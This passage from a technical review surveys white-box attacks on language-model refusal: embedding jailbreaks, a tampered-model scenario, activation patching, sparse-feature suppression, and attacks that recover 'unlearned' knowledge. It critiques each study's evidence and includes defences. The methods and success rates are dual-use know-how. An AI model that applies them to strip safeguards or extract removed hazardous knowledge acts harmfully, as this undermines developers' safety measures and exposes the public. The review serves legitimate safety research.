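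Two details of the scoring make the exact rates uncertain. The models continued their answers from the target opening, so the results combine the effect of the vectors with that of prefilling. The phrase list also seems to have caused errors. Mistral's success rate stayed at 97.7% in many of the tests, and the study lists 12 requests, 2.3% of the 520, that nearly always failed. All 12 contain the letters "legal", usually as part of "illegal". The filter probably counted answers as refusals when they repeated the request.

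Schwinn and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the answers, a gauge of fluency that is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Answers produced under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary answers, so the attack did not generally turn the output into random tokens. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, so a low score does not prove that an answer is useful. The study used the same attack to recover facts that a model's developers had trained it to forget.

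### Changing the request's own embeddings

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested the in-place attack that the earlier study avoided. Its method, Prompt Embedding Optimization, adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the original embeddings. If an attempt fails, the method restarts from the original request with a different target.

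The team attacked Vicuna 7B, Llama-2 7B, Qwen3 4B and Llama-3.2 3B. Two judge models assessed each full answer, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the answer harmful. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Attack | AdvBench (520 requests) | HarmBench (320 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the request's own embeddings | 71.7–78.7% | 37.5–50.0% |
| Extra vectors after the request | 18.1–49.2% | 16.9–39.4% |
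| GCG text suffix | 8.5–37.5% | 6.9–26.3% |

The team recovered the original text every time they converted the altered vectors to their nearest tokens. The vectors also kept enough of the request's meaning for most answers to stay on topic.

The evidence that in-place changes are better than extra vectors is weaker than the table suggests. The in-place attack could retry failed requests with new targets, while the other attacks had a single run. Li and colleagues report the first attempt's success rate separately, but they measured it only by searching for refusal phrases. By that measure, the first attempt succeeded less often on AdvBench than extra vectors did on three of the four models, for example 62.1% against 82.7% on Llama-3.2, so the retries may account for much of the advantage. The in-place attack also had more vectors to work with, because it could change every position in the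 prompt.

The requests that worked differed from model to model. On AdvBench, 43.5% of requests succeeded on all four models and 4.6% failed on all four, while on HarmBench 36.2% failed on all four. This suggests that the lower success rates on HarmBench come largely from a shared group of difficult requests. The study tested no defences and no model above 7 billion parameters.

### Embedding Poisoning

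*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the embeddings that doesn't use gradients. The method finds the word that makes a request most obviously harmful and changes a single coordinate of its embedding. It tries changes of different sizes, and classifiers label each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or a change of subject.

The search relies on a pattern that the team first observed with ten harmful questions on Llama-2. Small changes left the refusal in place, and large ones made the model talk about something else or produce gibberish. Changes in a middle range produced some answers that complied with the original request. The team found the same three ranges for every coordinate it examined.

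In the main test, the method succeeded on an average of 96.4% of 150 harmful questions across six models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. This test used a sampling temperature of 1, at which models output less likely tokens fairly often. At temperature 0, where they always output the most likely token, the average fell to 77.7%. The drop was largest for Llama-3.1 8B, from 99.3% to 62.3%.

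Part of the higher figure is probably luck. The search made an average of 42 queries per question and stopped at the first success, so random sampling had many chances to produce a harmful answer. Sampling the unaltered request as many times would show how much of the success comes from the changed embedding. The result at temperature 0 is better evidence for the method because randomness can't explain it.

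Yuan and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a tampered copy of a model. The weights are unchanged, but extra code detects particular requests and alters their embeddings as the model runs. Someone using the copy would only have to type the request. The attack threatens people who download models from strangers, but checking the files against the developer's published hashes would reveal the tampering. The method works less well on requests whose harmful meaning is spread over the whole sentence, and it depends on classifiers that sometimes disagree.

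### Using the same method to make answers safer

Small changes to the embeddings can also reduce harmful output. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts a prompt's embeddings to lower the harm score that OpenAI's moderation service gives the model's answer. This score is the highest of the service's scores across 13 harm categories.

The service doesn't supply a gradient, so the method estimates one from random changes to the embeddings:

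$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

Here $X$ contains the prompt's embeddings, and $\Phi(X)$ is the harm score of the answer they produce. Each $U_i$ is a random change, $\mu$ sets its size, and $N$ is the number of changes tried. For example, if $\mu$ is 0.1 and a change $U$ lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, the fraction is −1 and the estimate is $-U$. The method moves the embeddings against the estimated gradient, which in this example is along $U$, towards the safer answer. It also keeps the new embeddings close in direction to the originals.

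The team tested five models of 1 billion to 20 billion parameters on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 400 direct harmful requests. No flagged answers remained in four of the models. For Llama-3.1 8B, the number fell from 218 to 0 on the jailbreak prompts and from 17 to 0 on the direct requests, usually after one step. For Gemma 3 1B, 59 of 278 flagged answers remained on the jailbreak prompts and 14 of 42 on the direct requests. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's safety training may be too weak, or its embeddings too small, for a safe answer to lie nearby.

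The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because the same service guided the optimisation and judged the result. A second judge might still find harmful answers. But the direction in which the embeddings are changed clearly matters, since a defence that adds random noise to them left 199 flagged answers from Llama-3.1 on the jailbreak prompts and increased the number on the direct requests from 17 to 25.

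As with the in-place attack, the changed embeddings always converted back to the original text. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to how sparsely tokens fill the embedding space. A model has around 100,000 tokens in more than a thousand dimensions, so each token is the nearest one throughout a large region around it. An embedding can move enough within that region to change the model's answer.

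The team also tried to reverse the method to make answers more harmful, but failed. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training makes the area around a refusal resistant to attacks that use few resources. Li and colleagues, however, used exact gradients to find harmful answers close to the original embeddings, which suggests a narrower conclusion. The reversed method was guided only by the harm score, which hardly varies and gives no useful direction when a model refuses before and after every random change.

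### Why the attacks seldom work through text

A service that accepts only text looks up the embeddings itself, so an attacker has to turn the optimised vectors into tokens. The obvious way is to replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. In the two-dimensional example, this would move (0.9, 0.1) back to (1, 0), undoing the step. It also undoes an in-place attack, because the nearest tokens are those of the original request. An extra vector may instead become an unrelated token that has none of the vector's effect.

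In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack designed to make reasoning models think without end. They optimised a single vector and placed it before maths problems. It kept the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek Llama model writing up to the length limit on all 50 test problems. Converting the vector to the nearest token returned the loss to about its level before optimisation.

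The team tried three remedies, none of which worked. They added random noise during optimisation so that the vector would tolerate larger errors, converted the vector to tokens at regular intervals as they optimised, and tried other ways of measuring which token was nearest. The vector became robust to noise, but the nearest real token was still too far away. This attack targets reasoning length rather than refusal, but the conversion problem is the same.

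Optimising embeddings can also produce prompts made of real tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes an earlier method, PEZ, that converts the vectors to real tokens at every step before computing the loss, then uses the gradient to update the underlying vectors. The loss therefore always reflects text that someone could type. PEZ found working prompts for image generators and text tasks, but it gives up much of the freedom that makes embedding attacks strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient-based attacks on text brittle because of this conversion.

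Embedding attacks can still help to predict how well a model will resist text attacks, mainly when the test uses a small sample of requests. Beyer and colleagues tested this on 33 open-weight models, judging the predictions against the success of the six text attacks. With fewer than 50 requests, embedding attacks ranked the models more accurately than asking the harmful questions directly. With more requests, asking directly was more accurate, even though it rarely succeeded.

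### Whether a forced opening leads to real content

The loss covers only the opening of the answer, so the attack depends on the model continuing to comply, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* describes as staying in an affirmative "mode". This is plausible because Lyu and colleagues found that base models predict the later tokens of a harmful answer much more confidently once its opening is in place. But a model can write the opening and then refuse, change the subject or repeat itself.

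Li and colleagues scored the same AdvBench answers in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by asking the two judges.

| Model | Extra vectors: no refusal phrase | Extra vectors: judged harmful | In place: no refusal phrase | In place: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 70.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9% | 18.3% | 38.7% | 72.7% |
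| Llama-3.2 3B | 82.7% | 18.1% | 88.3% | 75.6% |

The phrase search can be very misleading. In the extra-vector attack on Llama-3.2, at least 64% of all answers contained none of the listed phrases, but at least one of the two judges did not find them harmful. Yuan and colleagues found a smaller gap when they repeated the attack on Llama-2. Nearly every attempt produced the target opening, but classifiers that assessed the full answer counted only 74% as successful.

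Li and colleagues read some of the answers on which the two measures disagreed. In one case, Llama-2 agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then listed flour, water, salt and baking soda. Other answers were screenplays based on the request, a few characters repeated over and over, or refusals in Chinese, which a list of English phrases can't detect.

The phrase search also counts some harmful answers as refusals. On Qwen3, it counted only 38.7% of the in-place attacks as successes, while the judges counted 72.7%. Many harmful answers include a warning that something is illegal or dangerous, and the search treats such words as a refusal. Across both sets of requests and all four models, the judges agreed that 63.6% of the answers to the in-place attack were harmful. They disagreed on 13.9%, and another 19.0% contained none of the refusal phrases but were judged harmless by both.

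A forced opening is therefore weak evidence by itself, although real content often follows. The judges' verdict also leaves open whether the content is correct, since an answer can be harmful in intent and still contain instructions that would not work. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether pushing a model towards an affirmative reply makes it invent more.

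## Other changes inside the network: optimised perturbations, patched activations and sparse features

Directional ablation removes one vector, computed in advance by averaging, from every activation. Other interventions between the input and the output use an optimiser to search for a change to the hidden activations, copy in activations from a run on another prompt, or use a trained autoencoder to split an activation into parts and suppress some of them.

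### Optimised latent perturbations

A latent perturbation is the hidden-layer counterpart of an embedding attack. The attacker supplies prompts and target replies, and an optimiser searches for a vector $\delta$ to add to the residual stream at layer $l$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(h^{(l)}+\delta;\; y\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the original activation, $y$ is the target reply, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy of that reply. If a gradient step makes $\delta$ longer than the limit $\epsilon$, the optimiser scales it back to length $\epsilon$. With a limit of 2.5, for example, (3, 4, 0) becomes (1.5, 2, 0).

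Developers can also train a model to withstand such perturbations (latent adversarial training), which turns the search into half of a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta,\; h^{(l)}+\delta\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model behaves safely. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise this loss, and the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep it low even for the worst $\delta$. Once the weights are public, the attacker only has to solve the inner maximisation over $\delta$.

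An embedding attack has to act through every layer, including the early ones that process the wording of the request, whereas a latent perturbation doesn't affect those layers and only has to influence the later ones. The perturbation can also put the residual stream into a state that no input would produce.

In the earlier three-number example, a harmful request produced (5, 5, 2) and the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the loss depended only on the component along that direction, the best perturbation of length 5 would be (−3, −4, 0), which is the same as subtracting the difference in means. In a real network the loss depends on much more than that component, and the optimiser can use any change that lowers it. With a separate $\delta$ for each prompt, it may make the model produce the target words without eliciting any suppressed behaviour.

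Che and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising a single perturbation to work on many prompts. This was one of 11 attacks they ran on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which were trained to refuse harmful requests. Every kind of safety training was vulnerable to tampering, but that result also covers embedding attacks and fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about latent perturbations.

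### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Researchers mostly use it to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour. If copying one attention head's output from an answered prompt into a refused one makes the model answer, that head probably matters for refusal. Bin Safi used patching to restore refusals, and Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to make failed jailbreak suffixes succeed.

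*Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) uses patching as an attack. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless "twin" that differs by as few tokens as possible. For a model trained to refuse geography questions, the request might be "What is the capital of Canada?" and the twin "What is the anthem of Canada?"

The software runs both prompts and compares their vectors at the last token of the prompt. Wherever a coordinate $k$ differs by more than a threshold $\tau$, it moves the request's value towards the twin's:

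$$h_k' = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,h_k^{\text{twin}} + \gamma\,h_k & \text{if } |h_k - h_k^{\text{twin}}| > \tau \\ h_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original value to keep. Suppose the request gives (5, 5, 2), the twin gives (1, 4, 2), $\tau$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Only the first coordinate differs by more than 2, so the result is (3, 5, 2). The software then computes the next layer from the patched vector, compares it with the twin's vector for that layer, and so on through the network.

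If the attack replaces too many coordinates, the model answers the twin question instead. For example, the geography model might reply "O Canada". If the attack replaces too few, the model still refuses.

The main target was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has several times as many in total. Jenny and colleagues tried 32 combinations of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ on each of AdvBench's 520 requests. GPT-4.1 filtered out refusals and irrelevant answers, a judge model ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs, and the team read the top three. They counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was specific enough to act on. It succeeded on 32.8% of requests, compared with 7.1% for the unmodified model.

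The standard is stricter than a search for refusal phrases, but the comparison is between the best of 32 attempts and one ordinary answer. The result also depends on how much work goes into the twins. On cyberattack requests, trying up to three twins raised the success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%. There is little evidence for small models. Jenny and colleagues report that the attack also worked on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, but they give no success rates, and Mistral needed quite different settings.

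The attack also gives some evidence of where refusal arises. The two runs began to diverge at intermediate layers. Patching the token that carried the harmful meaning worked no better than patching the last token, which fits the earlier evidence that the refusal signal collects at the end of the prompt.

### Which components carry the signal

Interventions on individual components can locate the signal more precisely. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction from the outputs of separate attention and MLP blocks instead of from the whole residual stream. They started with every block before a chosen layer and dropped from that set the ones that made the least difference.

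In four models of 2 billion to 24 billion parameters, treating 28% to 48% of the blocks was enough to keep 88% to 101% of the effect. Treating only the remaining blocks gave 1.6% attack success in Gemma 2 2B but 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so refusal seems to be more redundant in Qwen.

Siu and colleagues also report that about half the coordinates of the refusal direction account for most of its effect, and infer that refusal lines up with particular coordinates of the residual stream. This is much less convincing. They masked all but the largest coordinates, keeping enough to hold 95% of the vector's squared length, which took 51% to 54% of them. If the coordinates were drawn at random from a normal distribution, it would take about 55%. As a check, they rotated the direction at random and found that the masked vector no longer worked. But they didn't rotate the activations to match, so they were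 in effect ablating a random direction, which would probably have failed without the mask too.

Cheng and colleagues passed three refusal vectors through the value and output matrices of individual attention heads to see what each head would add to the residual stream, then looked for the vocabulary tokens closest to the result. In Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 16 produced words related to "forbidden" for all three vectors. Another head seemed to counteract steering, since its output matched harm-related words only after they reversed the output's sign. They picked the words from each head's top 20, so these labels are suggestive at best.

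Their ablations are stronger evidence. Removing the vector's direct effect on the attention values lowered steering's success rate by 47 percentage points on average, and removing its direct effect on the MLPs lowered it by 45. Attention heads therefore explain only part of how steering works.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few at a time. Each vector $d_i$ is a feature, and its activation $z_i$ measures how strongly it is present:

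$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the function $f$ compute the feature activations and set most of them to zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary contains many more features than the activation vector has numbers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, the autoencoder describes each vector of 2,048 numbers with 50 of 32,768 features.

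The rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ is never exact, so an intervention usually keeps the error $h - \hat{h}$ and changes only the selected features $S$:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i$$

In the toy model from the first section, the final vector (1.5, 4, 3) gave "Sorry" a probability of 69%. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs this vector as 3.5 × (0, 1, 0) + 3 × (0.5, 0, 1) = (1.5, 3.5, 3), with an error of (0, 0.5, 0). Setting the first feature to zero and adding the error back gives (1.5, 0.5, 3), which raises the probability of "Ottawa" to about 77%. The intervention does not remove the 0.5 of the refusal signal that was in the error. Its advantage over ablating a direction is that it changes nothing on a harmless prompt if the feature is inactive there.

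In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they first selected the features closest to the usual refusal direction. They then estimated each one's contribution to the first word of a refusal using attribution patching, which avoids a separate run for every feature by multiplying a gradient by the change that a patch would make. Finally, they multiplied the chosen features' activations by a negative number.

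The intervention bypassed refusals in both models. Choosing features only by their similarity to the refusal direction failed on Gemma, and attribution patching did poorly without that step first. The method's search therefore still depends on an averaged direction, even though it changes many features. Yeo and colleagues tested the features on the same requests they used to choose them, so the experiment shows that such features exist but not that one set works on new requests.

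The side effects differed between the models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ARC contains multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | Direction ablated | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

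In Gemma, suppressing features did less damage than ablating the direction, but in Llama it did more. Prediction error on ordinary text showed the same pattern. In Llama, suppressing features raised it from 1.840 to 1.960, while ablating the direction raised it only to 1.869.

Strengthening a refusal feature can do far more harm. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified one feature in Phi-3 Mini to make the model safer. At the stronger of two settings, refusals of unsafe prompts on one test set rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 68%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 36.0%. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the feature must affect more than refusal.

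### Harm features and refusal features

Researchers can also use sparse features to study whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Yeo and colleagues found features for seven categories of harm. They labelled the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features 100 times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that the category-specific harm features feed into the features shared across categories, but weaker evidence that the shared features represent refusal, since a general feature for harm would also appear in every category.

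Jailbreaks seem to weaken the shared features. When Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions, the refusal features in Gemma were 73% weaker for disguises that worked and 18% weaker for those that failed. In Llama, the figures were 40% and 10%. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the 25 most relevant features all weakened under jailbreaks and only six were active at all. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that a search limited to features active during a jailbreak would miss the others.

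The meaning of single features is much less clear. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks a refusal direction into features for apology, politeness, official language and similar styles. Only one of these features produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. Much of what looks like a refusal feature may therefore reflect the style of refusals.

### Backup features and the error term

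Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, ran a larger test on the same two models with 861 harmful requests. For each request, they searched for a set of features whose removal would make the model comply. The search succeeded on 33% of requests in Gemma, using 2,538 different features, and on 70% in Llama, using 110. Removing equal numbers of random active features made Gemma comply with five requests and Llama with none, so the choice of features mattered.

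Many of the chosen features were inactive before the intervention, yet leaving them out cut successes from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Prakash and colleagues conclude that suppressing some features causes inactive ones to activate and preserve the refusal.

In Llama, about 72% of the dormant features that switched on did so at the marker that begins the text, which casts some doubt on this explanation. The marker comes before the request, so attention can't bring it information about what the user asked. The features may be responding to the disruption caused by the ablation. Yeo and colleagues excluded this marker from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

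Suppressing features can also leave information in the part of an activation that the autoencoder does not explain. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested this by combining sparse features with an optimised perturbation. They held refusal features at a high value, which made a model refuse 24 AdvBench requests that it normally answered. An optimiser then searched for a bounded perturbation that would bring the answers back while leaving those features nearly unchanged:

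$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(h^{\text{def}}+\delta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_S(h^{\text{def}}+\delta) \approx c_S, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $h^{\text{def}}$ is the activation after the intervention, and $c_S$ contains the values at which the team held the features. The refusal disappeared in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 15 answers resembled the originals. On HarmBench, the refusal disappeared in all 43 cases, and 19 answers resembled the originals. Most of the effect came from the part of the perturbation that the autoencoder could not represent.

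The experiment shows that controlling a set of refusal features does not guarantee refusal. Cui and colleagues also argue that the unexplained part still contains enough information to produce the behaviour. This is harder to establish because they optimised each perturbation towards the model's original answer, so the optimiser may have supplied the missing information. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by using one perturbation for many prompts. Testing whether a perturbation of the same size can also produce an unrelated answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

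### Access, cost and precision

All three interventions require the weights, but they differ in what else they need and what they can reveal.

| | Optimised perturbation | Activation patching | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also needed | Target replies | A second, similar prompt | A trained autoencoder |
| Main cost | Gradient search | Repeated runs and writing twins | Feature search, and training if no autoencoder exists |
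| What changes | Any direction, up to a size limit | Chosen activations or coordinates | Chosen features |
| What it can reveal | Whether a small change can defeat refusal | Which layers or components matter | Which features contribute, and how they interact |

Che and colleagues used 600 forward and 600 backward passes to develop a latent perturbation, and the same number for an embedding attack. GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes, though far fewer backward ones. Activation Surgery took nearly ten minutes on average to make 32 attempts on one request to Llama 4 Scout, not counting the time to write the twin.

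Using sparse features takes less work if someone has already trained an autoencoder for the model. Public ones exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but O'Brien and colleagues trained their own for Phi-3 Mini. Even with a public autoencoder, the search by Prakash and colleagues took thousands of forward passes. They also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. A list of refusal features therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

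Directional ablation still looks like the better choice for someone who only wants to stop refusals. Yeo and colleagues treat it as the upper limit that feature methods try to approach, and Jenny and colleagues did not compare their attack with it. It also needs no twin prompts or autoencoder, and can be written permanently into the weights.

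## Recovering knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

A model that refuses to name the capital of Canada will usually name it once someone removes its refusal direction. Unlearning is more ambitious, since the model should do no better than guess even after someone has removed every safeguard. Developers want to remove hazardous knowledge, private facts and copyrighted books this way because retraining a model without the unwanted text is usually too expensive.

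### How unlearning is trained

Most methods continue training a finished model on two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains material it should keep. In simplified form, training minimises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[J_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[J_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

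$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. $J_{\text{retain}}$ is usually the ordinary prediction error, while $J_{\text{forget}}$ differs between methods. Gradient ascent uses the negative of the prediction error, so training makes the forget texts less likely. Preference training rewards "I don't know" over the true answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for forget texts towards a random vector.

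None of these losses measures what the weights still contain. In the toy model from the first section, the third number corresponds to "Ottawa". Training could stop the earlier layers from producing that number or teach a late layer to cancel it. Either change lowers the loss, so a low test score doesn't show which one happened.

Prompting alone can suggest that a model's knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that rephrasing a question or showing the model five examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the original performance. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own method, where fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%. Unrelated text is unlikely to teach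 a model the missing facts, so they were probably still in the weights.

### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the final weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the true answer been 1949:

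$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

$Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one reveals about the other. If $I$ is zero, no attack can extract the answer.

Because nobody can test every attack, Deeb and Roger instead choose facts that give no clues to one another, have the model unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two groups. They then retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If the model recalls facts from the second group, the retraining must have undone a general tendency to hide facts, because it contained no information about those facts.

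The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The team tried three unlearning methods at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Guessing can account for some of this recovery rate, but 88% is far above what guessing alone would produce. For example, if the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%.

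To check that the retraining did not teach the answers, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test group after retraining on the rest, not much better than chance. They also fine-tuned a model on all the birthdays and then had it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which matters because many unlearning studies use invented facts.

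A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others if each is hidden in a different part of the model. Comparisons between methods can also mislead, because a method with a lower score before the attack has more room to rise. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

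### Embedding attacks on Harry Potter and invented authors

Schwinn and colleagues applied their embedding attack to a public version of Llama-2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and optimised the input vectors to make the model begin its response with words that did not contain the answer. In some attacks, they also decoded text from the intermediate layers, in case the model still computed an answer that later layers suppressed.

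| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack combined with sampling | 38.2% |

The attack almost restored the original score, but the comparison favoured it. The original model had one attempt per question, while an attack succeeded if any of its many responses contained the right keyword. Random sampling without an attack did nearly as well, so much of the recovery may come from repeated attempts. The combined method beat the original model, which suggests the original would also have scored higher with more attempts.

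Schwinn and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model is first fine-tuned on all the authors and then unlearns some of them, here 1%. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. After two kinds of unlearning, the ROUGE scores were 0.28 and 0.26, and the attacks raised them to between 0.49 and 0.54. A fluent but false biography also shares words with a true one, so it is hard to tell how much of this increase is recovered knowledge without running the same attack on a model that was never trained on the authors.

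### Whether the attack supplies the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues ran such a control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), using a stronger version of the attack that optimises the vectors until the model produces the exact answer. On Llama-2, the attack needed an average of 3.07 vectors for a model that had never seen TOFU's fictitious authors, 2.95 for one trained on them, and 3.06 to 3.40 for models unlearned with seven different methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single vector could even make a model write 150 random characters.

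If an embedding attack is optimised to produce a known answer, its success is almost no evidence that the model knew that answer, because the optimiser has plenty of room to encode it in the input vector. As a rough calculation, a string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 options, contains about 983 bits of information. One input vector in Llama-2 7B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision.

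This objection is weaker against Schwinn and colleagues' attack. On TOFU, their target was always "Sure, the answer is", so the optimisation never used the answer. When they optimised universal vectors on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, the best vectors recovered 28.6% of the answers to the remaining questions, close to the 30.9% they recovered for the questions used in optimisation. The vectors can't contain answers to questions they weren't optimised on. Universal attacks also did better than individual ones on Harry Potter, which would be surprising if the attack worked mainly by forcing particular answers.

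An attack could raise a model's score on held-out questions without recovering knowledge, by making the model guess better or answer more confidently. The best control for this is a model that never knew the facts and undergoes the same attack.

### Steering towards a forgotten subject

*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) uses a steering vector instead of optimising for an answer. The method first makes anonymised versions of a question by replacing its names with unrelated ones. For "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?", these would ask about an ordinary person's best friend. The steering vector is the activation for the original question minus the average activation for the anonymised versions at the same layer, which leaves whatever is specific to Harry Potter. The method adds a multiple of this vector while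 the model produces the first token of its answer.

The team sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and scored each answer by how often its most common word appeared across the samples. They then measured how well this score separated correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original Llama-2 model reached 0.98 and the unlearned one 0.75, which steering raised to 0.92. This attack helps the attacker pick out the right answer, unlike one that counts as successful if the right answer appears anywhere among many responses. But the unlearned model was already leaking a good deal before the attack.

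Steering failed on more specific facts. For 40 questions about two TOFU authors, it left the frequency of correct answers unchanged or lowered it in almost every case. When an editing method had replaced single facts, such as a person's native language, with false ones, steering weakened the false answer but did not restore the true one. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the link between Harry Potter and his best friend from many books, scripts and articles, but the link between an invented author and a birthplace from perhaps only one sentence. This is plausible, but each test also used a different model and unlearning method, so the breadth of the subject may not be the only cause.

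*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, June 2026) did recover facts about TOFU authors, using a different steering vector. The researchers translated the benchmark into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors. Comparing activations before and after unlearning suggested that it had mainly changed the later layers.

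To capture this change as a vector, the team took the model from before unlearning and had a copy of it unlearn a different group of authors. The average difference between the copy and the original, scaled to length 1, gave a vector $g$ for each layer. They then subtracted it from the activations $h$ of the model under attack, with $\alpha$ controlling the strength:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, g$$

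Applying the vector recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size had a much weaker and less consistent effect. Although the vector came from English questions about other authors, it also restored some answers in the other four languages, so it seems to reverse a general suppression signal rather than supply facts.

The method is less impressive as an attack. Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength using the forgotten questions themselves, and describe the result as an upper limit on what an attacker could recover. An attacker would also need the model from before unlearning to compute the vector, and could just ask that model the questions.

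### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

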